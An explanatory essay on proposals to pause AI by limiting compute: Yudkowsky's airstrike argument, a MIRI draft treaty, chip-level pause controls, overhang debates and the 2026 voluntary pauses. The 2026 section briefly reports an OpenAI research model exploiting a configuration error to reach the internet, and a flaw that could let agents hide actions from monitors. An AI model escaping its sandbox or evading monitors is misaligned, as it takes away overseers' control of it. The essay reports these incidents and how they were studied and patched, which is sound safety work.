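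A gaming card that is useless for dangerous training today might be enough later, and a government that had ignored it would not know where it was. This is probably the best argument for tracking *all* GPUs, although Yudkowsky doesn't make it in the essay. A more immediate reason to track sales is that if governments only closed the known clusters, a buyer could assemble a new one elsewhere. Yudkowsky writes only that all GPUs sold should be tracked. He does not specify who would keep the records or what to do about the GPUs that people already owned.

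The last step is to use force against anyone who defies the ban. Yudkowsky writes that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a violation of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He adds that diplomats should treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

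### How much depends on the premise?

Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone could still accept part of this list. Records of chip sales help a government enforce export controls. Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which developers to examine, as the EU does. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also reduce other risks, such as mass unemployment and criminal misuse of AI, so people who don't worry about a machine takeover might support it.

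The ban's indefinite length and the closing of clusters are harder to justify on those grounds. People can recover from a wave of cyberattacks and write better rules afterwards, so a government worried mainly about cyberattacks could let development continue with precautions. Stopping development in advance makes sense if people might not recover from the first failure.

The willingness to risk nuclear war depends most on the premise. Suppose that a data center, if left alone, has a probability $p$ of leading to human extinction. Suppose also that destroying it has a probability $r$ of starting a nuclear war, which would kill a fraction $f$ of humanity. If the strike works, and we count only people alive now, it saves lives on average when

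$$p > r \times f.$$

If $p$ is close to 1, as Yudkowsky believes, the strike is worth almost any risk. If $p$ is 1 percent and a nuclear war would kill half of humanity, the strike is worth it only when $r$ is below 2 percent. That might be true of a strike on a country without nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies, but nobody could be confident of it for a strike on Russia.

The danger from one data center, $p$, could be far smaller than the danger from AI as a whole. A person who puts the overall risk at 20 percent might think that a single cluster slightly over the limit adds almost nothing to it. A good reply from Yudkowsky's side is that an unpunished breach could end the ban, because other countries would have little reason to hold back once one had got away with it. Then $p$ would be closer to the full 20 percent. So people who agree about the dangers of AI may still disagree about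 force, partly because they disagree about how easily the ban would collapse.

### The argument over force

Press coverage focused on the most dramatic lines. Business Insider called the essay alarming and led with "shut it all down". The Latin Times quoted Yudkowsky's comparison of a superintelligence to an alien civilization that thinks at millions of times human speed, and his ranking of AI above nuclear war. The essay also came up at a White House press briefing. Among people who already worried about AI, some feared the essay would drive away potential allies, while others were relieved that someone had publicly asked for measures as large as they thought the problem required.

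The most common objection was that Yudkowsky had called for violence. His defenders answered that every serious treaty rests on some threat of force, and that people don't normally describe support for a ban on chemical weapons as a call for violence. This defense works for a country that signs the agreement and then cheats, but the essay refers to a country outside the agreement, which would have promised nothing. Bombing it would be a preventive attack on a state for doing something other states had forbidden. Critics added that governments have seldom used force against violations of nuclear treaties, that the legality of doing so is doubtful, and that deliberately risking nuclear war over a violation would be new.

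A mistake is also possible. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programs that turned out not to exist. Satellite images of a data center do not show what is inside, so they could lead to the same kind of error.

Supporters of the threat can point to Israel's airstrikes on an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, neither of which led to a wider war. These cases suggest that a strong state can sometimes destroy a weaker state's facility without starting a war. But Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and Iraq and Syria had none, so the cases are little help in predicting what Russia or China would do.

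Yudkowsky replied to the charge on Twitter. He wrote that George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him to acknowledge "that politics rests on force", according to *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, a forum post that reproduces the reply. Orwell had described how totalitarian governments use vague language to win support for brutal policies. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who proposes a law should admit what enforcing it may involve.

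He returned to the subject in 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid from force they can't. A taxpayer knows that paying the tax keeps the police away. A government that knew which data centers were banned could likewise avoid an airstrike by not building one.

Yudkowsky also argues that private violence wouldn't work. If an attack ruined one AI company, its researchers would go to other companies and NVIDIA would sell the same chips to someone else. Shutting down 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay the same outcome, not save 5 percent of humanity. Only a rule that applies everywhere could change the outcome, and individuals can't impose one. He relies on this argument because it should persuade even a desperate person who has stopped caring about morality.

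A reader commented below the essay that states are not always predictable. Governments make exceptions to their own rules, and some hold power by being unaccountable. This is a serious problem for enforcing a ban by international force, because a small country cannot plan around a rule that powerful states apply to their enemies but not to their friends.

Yudkowsky answers the fear of escalation by arguing that clear threats prevent wars. He cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook polite British warnings for weakness, and that Saddam Hussein misread American diplomats before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. If the great powers would destroy a forbidden data center, he argues, other countries need to know that in advance, whether or not they share the fear behind it. He gives the example of North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips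 and built an unmonitored data center, he writes, the United States and China should first ask it to stop and then destroy the building with conventional weapons. He does not think North Korea would answer with a nuclear attack, because it would not survive the response.

In this example the United States and China have both joined the agreement, so it doesn't involve the United States bombing Chinese data centers. If China had not joined, the threat of force would have to apply to China too, and the scheme would be about as dangerous as its critics say.

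Yudkowsky also complains of being misquoted. He is right that he never wrote of "bombing datacenters" or "nuking" them, and a state enforcing a treaty does differ from a man with a truck bomb. He considers the taboo on the first use of nuclear weapons one of the great achievements since 1945. But critics had a basis for connecting his proposal to nuclear war, because he had proposed that governments accept some risk of a nuclear exchange, though not that they start one.

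Another objection is that a worldwide ban would require a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky answers that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought stopping the spread of nuclear weapons would require one too. Governments slowed the spread without one, and most people have never had to deal with an IAEA inspector. How well the comparison holds depends on how many people the rules affect, and tracking "all GPUs sold" would affect a great many.

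### From the essay to a draft treaty

A November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organization, has the same purpose as the *TIME* essay but replaces several of the essay's measures. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people go on using existing AI. Both countries would be the initial members of an Executive Council. A technical body would run inspections and adjust the limits, and each Council member could veto its decisions.

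The limits on training depend on the size of the run. The last column adds models from the earlier tables.

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Past runs of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No permission needed | |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site | GPT-3, Chinchilla |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception | PaLM, GPT-4 |
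| Further training of a model from before the treaty, above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned | |

GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the ban allows, so the draft treaty is much stricter than the pause letter. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above that limit. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, and no treaty could recall them, so the draft limits further training instead.

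They chose $10^{24}$ because they expect models below it to be safe with the training methods of 2025, and because it leaves some room for methods to improve. Like the Future of Life Institute, they use compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, though they would have preferred to limit capabilities directly.

The draft restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, so that the limits need not fall by a factor of three every year. The 2023 essay had no such measure. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because otherwise consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and governments would have to monitor them. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of through interviews and embedded auditors. They admit that a small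 group working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

The draft requires registration of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, rather than tracking all GPUs. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough links, or work together on the same job. Owners would have to keep these clusters in declared facilities, give the technical body the chips' serial numbers where available, and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. A big data center could stay in place and in private hands, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

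The number 16 follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, which is half its maximum speed for low-precision arithmetic. Sixteen of them would then take a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$. The next table shows the same calculation for other clusters and the date by which inspectors should have registered them.

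| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Inspectors would register each cluster at about the time it could first finish a banned run, except for the very largest clusters, which are hard to hide anyway. This timetable conflicts with the text of the treaty, which gives countries 120 days to find and register every cluster of more than 16 chips. Two years looks more realistic, because Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be easy to find and those below 100 to be quite difficult.

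Owners of up to 16 H100s would not have to register them. Governments would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales and notice anyone combining loose chips into a larger cluster. Scher and colleagues also considered a formal register of these chips, but expected few to remain unaccounted for once inspectors had listed the clusters. They hoped whistleblowers would report secret clusters. Inspectors would track new AI chips more strictly, following them from the factory until someone installs them in a declared cluster. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex.

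### Checking and punishing under the draft

Inspectors would have continuous access to the registered clusters. They could use cameras, measure power consumption, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training needs faster connections than running a finished model. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

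Outside the registered sites, the coalition would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers with a right to asylum, and inspections of suspicious places within 24 hours of a demand. But these challenge inspections require consensus on the Executive Council, so as long as the United States and China are its only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Finding that one of them had broken the treaty seems to require the same consensus.

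The coalition could therefore inspect a small country against its will, but it could not do the same to either superpower. Each superpower would have to rely on its own spies to watch the other. To allow for this, the draft gives both of them everything the technical body learns.

The draft is more lenient towards a country that uses force. Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. The Executive Council would review the action, but the member wouldn't need its approval beforehand.

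These conditions develop one sentence in *TIME* into something closer to law, and they rule out some of the abuses that critics feared. They don't solve the problem of countries outside the agreement. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but non-members would not. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Applying that phrase to a country training a model would require a very broad reading.

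A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment. Even after leaving, it could be attacked for trying to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs despite sanctions.

They admit other weaknesses. They call their numerical limits guesses and say the political will for the treaty does not exist. They acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, and that governments could abuse its surveillance powers, but they think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of tyranny. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They also worry that a country could quickly resume banned AI development, because the treaty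 leaves the chips in existence. Yudkowsky's original demand to shut down the large clusters would have slowed this.

The treaty also assumes that finished models cannot do much to improve AI themselves. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously have that ability. If later models gain it, inspectors will have to examine what models do as well as what developers train, which would be more intrusive and might not work.

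No government has adopted the draft, but Yudkowsky was still recommending it in 2026. He says that when supporters of a national ban on new data centers asked his opinion, he told them a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from abroad. They later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules, though he says only that his influence was plausible.

### The "Compute Pause Button"

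A few months before the MIRI draft, a group that included Joep Meindertsma of the campaign organization PauseAI published *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which puts more of the enforcement into the hardware. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would let governments temporarily halt training above a chosen amount of compute. Most of its mechanisms come from earlier work at MIRI, so the two plans share many features, including a register of chips, identity checks on buyers and export controls.

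The button would be a set of restrictions inside the chips. One would cap the number of operations. Another, "offline licensing", would make a chip stop working unless its owner renewed its license. A third would let chips communicate only within a fixed group, so that an owner could not join many small groups into a large cluster. A government that wanted a pause could then stop renewing licenses instead of sending inspectors to every building. Al Ramiah and colleagues also expect violations, and they give seizing illegal chips and fining data centers as examples of punishment.

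Al Ramiah and colleagues are more specific than Yudkowsky about how the compute limit should fall. An expert panel would test new models on a broad set of tasks. When a model matched an earlier level of performance with less compute than the previous best, the panel could lower the limit. This ties the limit to measured progress, which is better than assuming a factor of three each year. But the panel can respond only after somebody has trained the more efficient model. They recommend a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and it would also help with this delay.

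The plan does not set a cluster limit as low as MIRI's. Al Ramiah and colleagues say regulatory proposals often use a figure of $10^{20}$ operations a second, which is about the capacity of 100,000 H100s. A rule at that level would exempt almost every owner, but 10,000 H100s could still reach MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in little more than a day.

Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that the technology or the political will exists, and they note that the hardware restrictions in particular are not ready for use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand secret cheating by a capable state. They think engineers could then fit the controls to existing chips in another one to two years, if governments already knew where the chips were.

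## Would a pause enforced through computing power have made AI safer?

The pause letter and the *TIME* essay both assumed that stopping large training runs would make people safer. In September 2023, writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many contributors worry about catastrophic risks from AI, spent a week debating whether it would. *Debate series: should we push for a pause on the development of AI?* announced three opening posts, in which David Manheim would explain what a pause could include, Nora Belrose would set out its risks, and Thomas Larsen would propose a specific policy.

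Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, complained that it means little to agree or disagree with a moratorium without knowing what it would forbid, when it would start and how anyone would enforce it. He knew of no concrete proposal he could support. Nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause, and he suspected that a voluntary one would be a smokescreen for companies to "keep doing everything and delay releases slightly".

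His own suggestion was for every country to immediately pass a law that, starting in 2025, would ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body with the power to refuse had reviewed it. In the meantime, governments would register models larger than GPT-3. People could keep using existing systems, and safety research could continue if it didn't involve building dangerous ones. The ban on each type of system would last until experts agreed that the type was safe.

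This proposal is much clearer about scope and timing than the pause letter, but enforcing it depends on a body that did not exist. Manheim told a commenter that governments would also have to track compute. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger (2023) agreed that the world needed a pause on large training runs under a multilateral agreement. Belrose did not expect such an agreement, and told Manheim in the comments on her own post that calling a pause a stopgap did not mean a global agreement would follow.

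### Would researchers have used the time well?

The main benefit of a pause is time for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, doubted that this time would help much. Researchers learn by watching a model misbehave, correcting it and trying again, and a pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align fairly well. She compared a pause with the years before GPT-3, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study and produced theories that she considered mostly useless.

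The comparison is strained, because researchers would still have had GPT-4 during a pause. But she is right that some problems appear only in stronger models. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and researchers could hardly have studied such behavior in GPT-4. The incident is also evidence against her optimism about how well alignment was going.

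The timing of a pause also matters. Zach Stein-Perlman argues in *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) that time is most valuable shortly before very dangerous models arrive, when researchers have better models to study and a clearer idea of the problem. Nick Bostrom reaches a similar view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he counts only the interests of people now alive. Many of them would die of old age or disease during a long delay, so he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many of the cases he models, he advises moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment (quoted on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026). On either argument, a six-month pause in 2023 would have come too early to do the most good.

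### The compute overhang

Belrose's best-known objection is that AI capabilities would jump suddenly when a pause ended. Chips get cheaper while developers wait, and training methods may improve too, so developers can then train a far stronger model than the last one without the usual steps in between. People call the progress that builds up during the pause a compute overhang or hardware overhang.

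In a hypothetical example, a developer has $100 million for a training run, which buys $10^{25}$ FLOP. Over the next five years, the price per operation falls to a quarter, and better methods make each operation 8 times as effective. The same budget then buys 4 × 8 = 32 times as much effective computing power. The rule determines how much of that gain the developer can use.

| Rule during the five years | Gain during the five years | Jump at the end |
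|---|---|---|
| No pause | 32 times | None |
| No training run above $10^{25}$ FLOP | 8 times | 4 times |
| No new frontier models, but research on methods continues | None | 32 times |
| No new frontier models and no research on methods | None | 4 times |

A fixed ceiling on compute leads to a smaller jump than a ban on new frontier models that lets research on methods continue, because developers under a ceiling can use better methods as they find them. The ceiling is therefore less effective as a pause but also less likely to end in a shock. Even in the worst row, the developer only catches up with where it would have been anyway, so the overhang makes a pause worse than no pause only if the suddenness itself does harm. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes people for often not saying whether they think an overhang would make a pause harmful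 or only less helpful than it looks.

Estimates of the speedup from hardware vary widely. If the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.5 years, as Belrose assumes, hardware alone would make AI 2.3 times faster after a three-year pause, 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated a factor of 64 after three years, assuming three new generations of gaming cards, each four times better than the last.

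Stein-Perlman thinks the overhang matters only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and they can then catch up quickly. He doubts that they could catch up completely. Developers learn from each run, so a run of $10^{28}$ FLOP would go better for a team that had done one of $10^{27}$ the year before. AI companies also pay for larger runs partly with revenue and investment that earlier models brought in. He proposes a gradually rising ceiling or safety audits of large runs instead of a ceiling that simply expires. Belrose expects politicians to bungle any such careful schedule.

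In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside cause paused progress and rapid catching up followed. He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, and meanwhile engineers developed the jet engine for aircraft. Once private buyers could get jet engines, drivers broke the record repeatedly within two years, though they didn't quite return to the old trend. Heninger later reported in a comment that naval tonnage between the world wars seemed to show this pattern for the United States, and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers.

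He suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and talented people leave a field that might stay closed. A ban on AI would also shrink one of the main markets for advanced chips, so chips would improve more slowly. Racing cars, by contrast, were never an important market for jet engines.

The last reason is convincing for a ban that closes data centers, but less so for a ceiling on training, since companies would still buy chips to run finished models. A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper with or without a pause. Heninger's search is a good reason not to assume a jump, but it can't rule one out for a technology that depends so heavily on one input.

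A more recent model treats faster progress after a pause as a possible advantage. In the preprint *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan assumes that each month with a powerful AI model in use carries some risk, and so does each step to a stronger one. A developer that resumes with more compute spends less time at each later level of capability, so it accumulates less of the monthly risk. Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and lasts 18 months without a pause. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 percent, even if safety research achieves nothing. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because people spend the year living with a more dangerous model.

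Gan takes the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents it as a judgment rather than an estimate. The result also depends on the assumption that taking a step twice as fast doesn't make it more dangerous. Gan acknowledges that people who fear an overhang believe it does, so the model doesn't refute them. It does show that the argument depends on how the danger grows with speed, which nobody has measured.

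### Who gains while others wait?

Belrose also expected a realistic pause to leave out major countries. Governments that stayed out would try to overtake the others, and researchers who cared least about safety could work remotely for foreign laboratories. Some would set up illegal laboratories and rent chips abroad. As the outsiders caught up, pressure to end the pause would grow, making a sudden end more likely. *We're not ready*, a post on pausing from the same forum, similarly warns that rules with many loopholes would lead people who worry about the risks to drop out of AI development while unconcerned people raced ahead.

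Manheim agreed with Belrose that a halt by one company or country would favor the least responsible developers. Belrose therefore opposed any halt, while Manheim concluded that it had to be international. They disagree mainly about whether governments can reach an agreement, and there was little evidence on that in 2023.

A country that stops alone may have longer than its lead suggests. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy. If $u$ is the ratio of copied progress to original progress at the moment of the halt, and the follower had been keeping pace until then,

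$$\frac{\text{time to catch up}}{\text{original lead}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}.$$

When about 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from copying, $u$ is about 3.9 and the ratio is 2. A leader six months ahead could then stop for a year before the follower caught up. Gan inferred the 80 percent figure, rather than measuring it, from the AI Futures Project's guess that a rival four to eight months behind would need about a year to catch up.

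If both countries stop, the danger is that one of them cheats. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a cheater can catch up. In Gan's example, a follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader, one that starts after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months. An inspectorate that took ten months to notice would catch the first follower before it reached the leader, but would be too late to catch the other two.

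Whether an agreement to pause can last depends on the cost of monitoring it. In one example with invented values for what each country stands to gain, both would have reason to keep the agreement for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, and doubling it means the agreement never works. Slowing the growth of compute would also help, which supports including limits on chip production in a pause.

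Gan's estimates of the benefit are just as sensitive to assumptions. Gan estimates that a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe if the danger ends everywhere once one country builds AI better than the best human experts. The chance is 79 percent if the other country's program stays dangerous until it builds such AI too.

### Surveillance and a ban without an end

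Belrose would oppose a pause even if every country joined. She fears that a world authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny, and refers readers to Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate, for the details. One guess, based on the human brain, is that training a human-level AI would take about $10^{24}$ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. If chips improve as fast as Belrose expects, that falls to about $60,000 after ten years and $4,000 after twenty, even without better training methods. The argument is that, as training gets cheaper, the authorities would eventually have to watch small businesses and private homes. They would also have to stop people from publishing better training methods, which most countries protect as free speech.

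GPT-4 took about 20 times that much compute and was not a human-level AI, so in 2023 nobody knew how to build one for $1 million. The argument is about what a ban would require after decades. For a ban of a few years, inspectors would probably need to check only large data centers.

Supporters of a pause can also answer that governments would more likely give up the ban than search people's homes. If they are right, tyranny is less likely, but the ban would fail. This objection applies more strongly to Yudkowsky's plan, which needs to last for decades, than to Manheim's, which would end restrictions on each kind of system once experts judged it safe.

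Short bans can turn into long ones. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear power program for three months and went on to close all its reactors. On the other hand, Heninger describes a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. It began in 1974, and a conference replaced it with strict guidelines the next year. The length of an AI pause might depend on what evidence of safety governments demanded. If they wanted proof that a new model wasn't hiding its intentions, developers might be unable to provide it for decades.

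Belrose's concerns about surveillance and an overhang apply to different scenarios. An overhang would cause a sudden jump in AI progress only if the ban ended, and a ban that ended after two years wouldn't require surveillance in every home. Her concerns are consistent because she claims only that every version of a pause would go wrong in some way. But a longer ban would also make the eventual jump look more frightening, which could persuade governments to extend the ban again.

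### Who would control the chips?

Critics also worried that restrictions would put AI in the hands of a few companies and governments. Quintin Pope's contribution to the debate, which Belrose recommends, states this concern in its title, *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse*. Monitoring could contribute to this centralization. Lukas Gloor, who supported limits on compute, commented on Manheim's post that he wanted people to use chips through cloud companies and data centers instead of owning them, because centralized access is easier to monitor. The cloud companies and the officials supervising them would then decide who could do large-scale AI research.

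A ceiling on computing power that applies to everyone hurts the leading laboratories most. Stein-Perlman lists this as a drawback, since they lose their advantage and more companies end up at the frontier. Licenses are more likely to favor large companies, which can afford lawyers, audits and secure buildings. Manheim's review body would in effect license anything larger than GPT-4. It could help small developers by exempting small models and publishing its reasons for refusing an application, but the body and the governments behind it would still decide who may build the strongest systems.

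Doing nothing also leaves that power unevenly spread, because few organizations can pay for a frontier training run. The choice between regulating and doing nothing depends on whether a regulator would restrain those organizations or protect them from competitors.

### The pauses of 2026

Three years later, some of the leading companies voluntarily paused training. M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared that August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but added that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same.

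OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model reached the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments, then repaired the flaws they found. The Straits Times, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organizations, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier that year. One of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the repairs.

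Anthropic delayed training its next model without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training from November until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). More than 100 employees were moving to safety-related work. Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which would make up for part of the delay (UA.News, 2026, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*).

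Both companies say they did more than slightly delay releases, as Manheim had suspected they would. They used the time mostly for security work, where engineers can fix a known list of faults. Anthropic had dealt with more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Better security is useful, but it is much easier to achieve than learning how to make a superintelligence safe, which Yudkowsky thought would need decades.

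The pauses were too short to test the overhang argument. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it grows by about 17 percent during a six-week delay.

OpenAI said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. A company acting alone seems able to pause for weeks, but the benefits claimed in 2023 for a pause mostly needed months or years.

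Competitors learned of both pauses from the companies' own statements, and neither company had to prove to a rival that its chips had stopped training. Amodei now says only a law can ensure wide compliance. An American law could bind OpenAI and Anthropic equally, but it would not apply to Chinese developers, whose models he estimates are at most 6 to 12 months behind.

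## What would OpenAI's "IAEA for superintelligence" have inspected?

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority to inspect the most powerful AI projects, so that competitors would not have to take each other's word. Sam Altman, company president Greg Brockman and then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever made the proposal in a short post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. By superintelligence they meant something stronger still, "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as people at most mental work.

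The authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It could also restrict how widely a developer deployed a system and decide how well the developer had to secure it. Each country would still decide what an AI may say.

This authority would have had nothing to inspect in 2023. Altman and his co-authors gave no figure for the threshold, but they placed it far above existing AI, whose risks they thought comparable to those of other internet technologies. They wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build models below the threshold without licenses or audits. GPT-4, which the pause letter had used as its threshold two months earlier, would have been exempt.

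Altman had sounded stricter six days earlier, on 16 May, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. He asked for a new American agency to license the development of large-scale models, along with safety standards and compulsory audits, according to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI*. The Decoder reports that he had already called for an agency like the IAEA at the hearing. Quartz found it unclear which models would be exempt from licensing. A "large-scale" model might be the next GPT or something ten years away.

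The hearing drew criticism for its friendliness. In International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said it did not sound "oriented around accountability", and the ethicist Ravit Dotan reported a concern among small AI companies that regulation might work only for big ones. The exemption partly addresses that concern, because a start-up far below the threshold would not need a license. The exemption also meant that OpenAI was asking for strict rules on products it did not yet sell.

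### A speed limit and a way to check it

Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the rules that the international authority might one day impose. Individual countries would then make such rules binding, and the authority itself would come last. The three men wrote that "tracking compute and energy usage could go a long way" and that it gave them some hope that the idea was practical.

They did not explain how the tracking would work. Electricity use is most helpful as a check on what an owner declares. The Amazon machine described earlier draws about 1.25 kilowatts for each H100, so the 6,400 H100s in a 90-day run on the scale of GPT-4 would draw about 8 megawatts. Many factories use that much, so inspectors could not identify a training run from its electricity use alone. But 1,000 H100s would draw only about 1.25 megawatts, so an owner who declared that many and drew 8 megawatts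 would have to explain the difference.

The post also suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Governments could set up one large project for existing efforts to join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast capability at the frontier grew each year, with the new organization backing the agreement.

Such a speed limit would be hard to enforce by counting chips. Suppose negotiators measure capability by effective compute, which is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by how much developers get out of each one. If the agreement allows effective compute to grow by a factor $G$ each year, and better methods already multiply it by $a$, then

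$$\text{allowed yearly growth in training compute} = \frac{G}{a}.$$

Training compute for notable models was growing about fourfold a year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods multiply effective compute by a further factor of three each year ($a = 3$), so effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year. Limiting that growth to sixfold would let developers double their training compute each year. A threefold limit would freeze training compute, and a twofold limit would force developers to cut it by a third each year. Inspectors could measure compute from chips and power meters, but they would need to see developers' research to learn $a$.

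At the end of the post, the three men argued that stopping superintelligence altogether would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail, because superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year and more people are trying to build it. This seems to undercut the rest of the post, since falling costs would also give an inspectorate more places to search. But a developer that may continue under supervision has less reason to hide than one that must stop.

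### What the IAEA can and cannot do

The IAEA was founded in 1957, and its statute tasks it with spreading the peaceful use of nuclear energy and ensuring, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Its early inspections covered only research reactors and small power reactors, according to Haydn Belfield of Cambridge, who defends the analogy in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Most of the IAEA's inspection work today comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Countries that join without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept IAEA checks on all their nuclear material.

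The checks are a form of bookkeeping. Each country declares what it has at each site, and inspectors compare the declarations with their own measurements, using seals and cameras to make sure that nothing moves between visits. For each site and period they calculate

$$\text{missing material} = \text{opening stock} + \text{additions} - \text{removals} - \text{closing stock}.$$

If the result is larger than measurement error can explain, the country has to account for the difference. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

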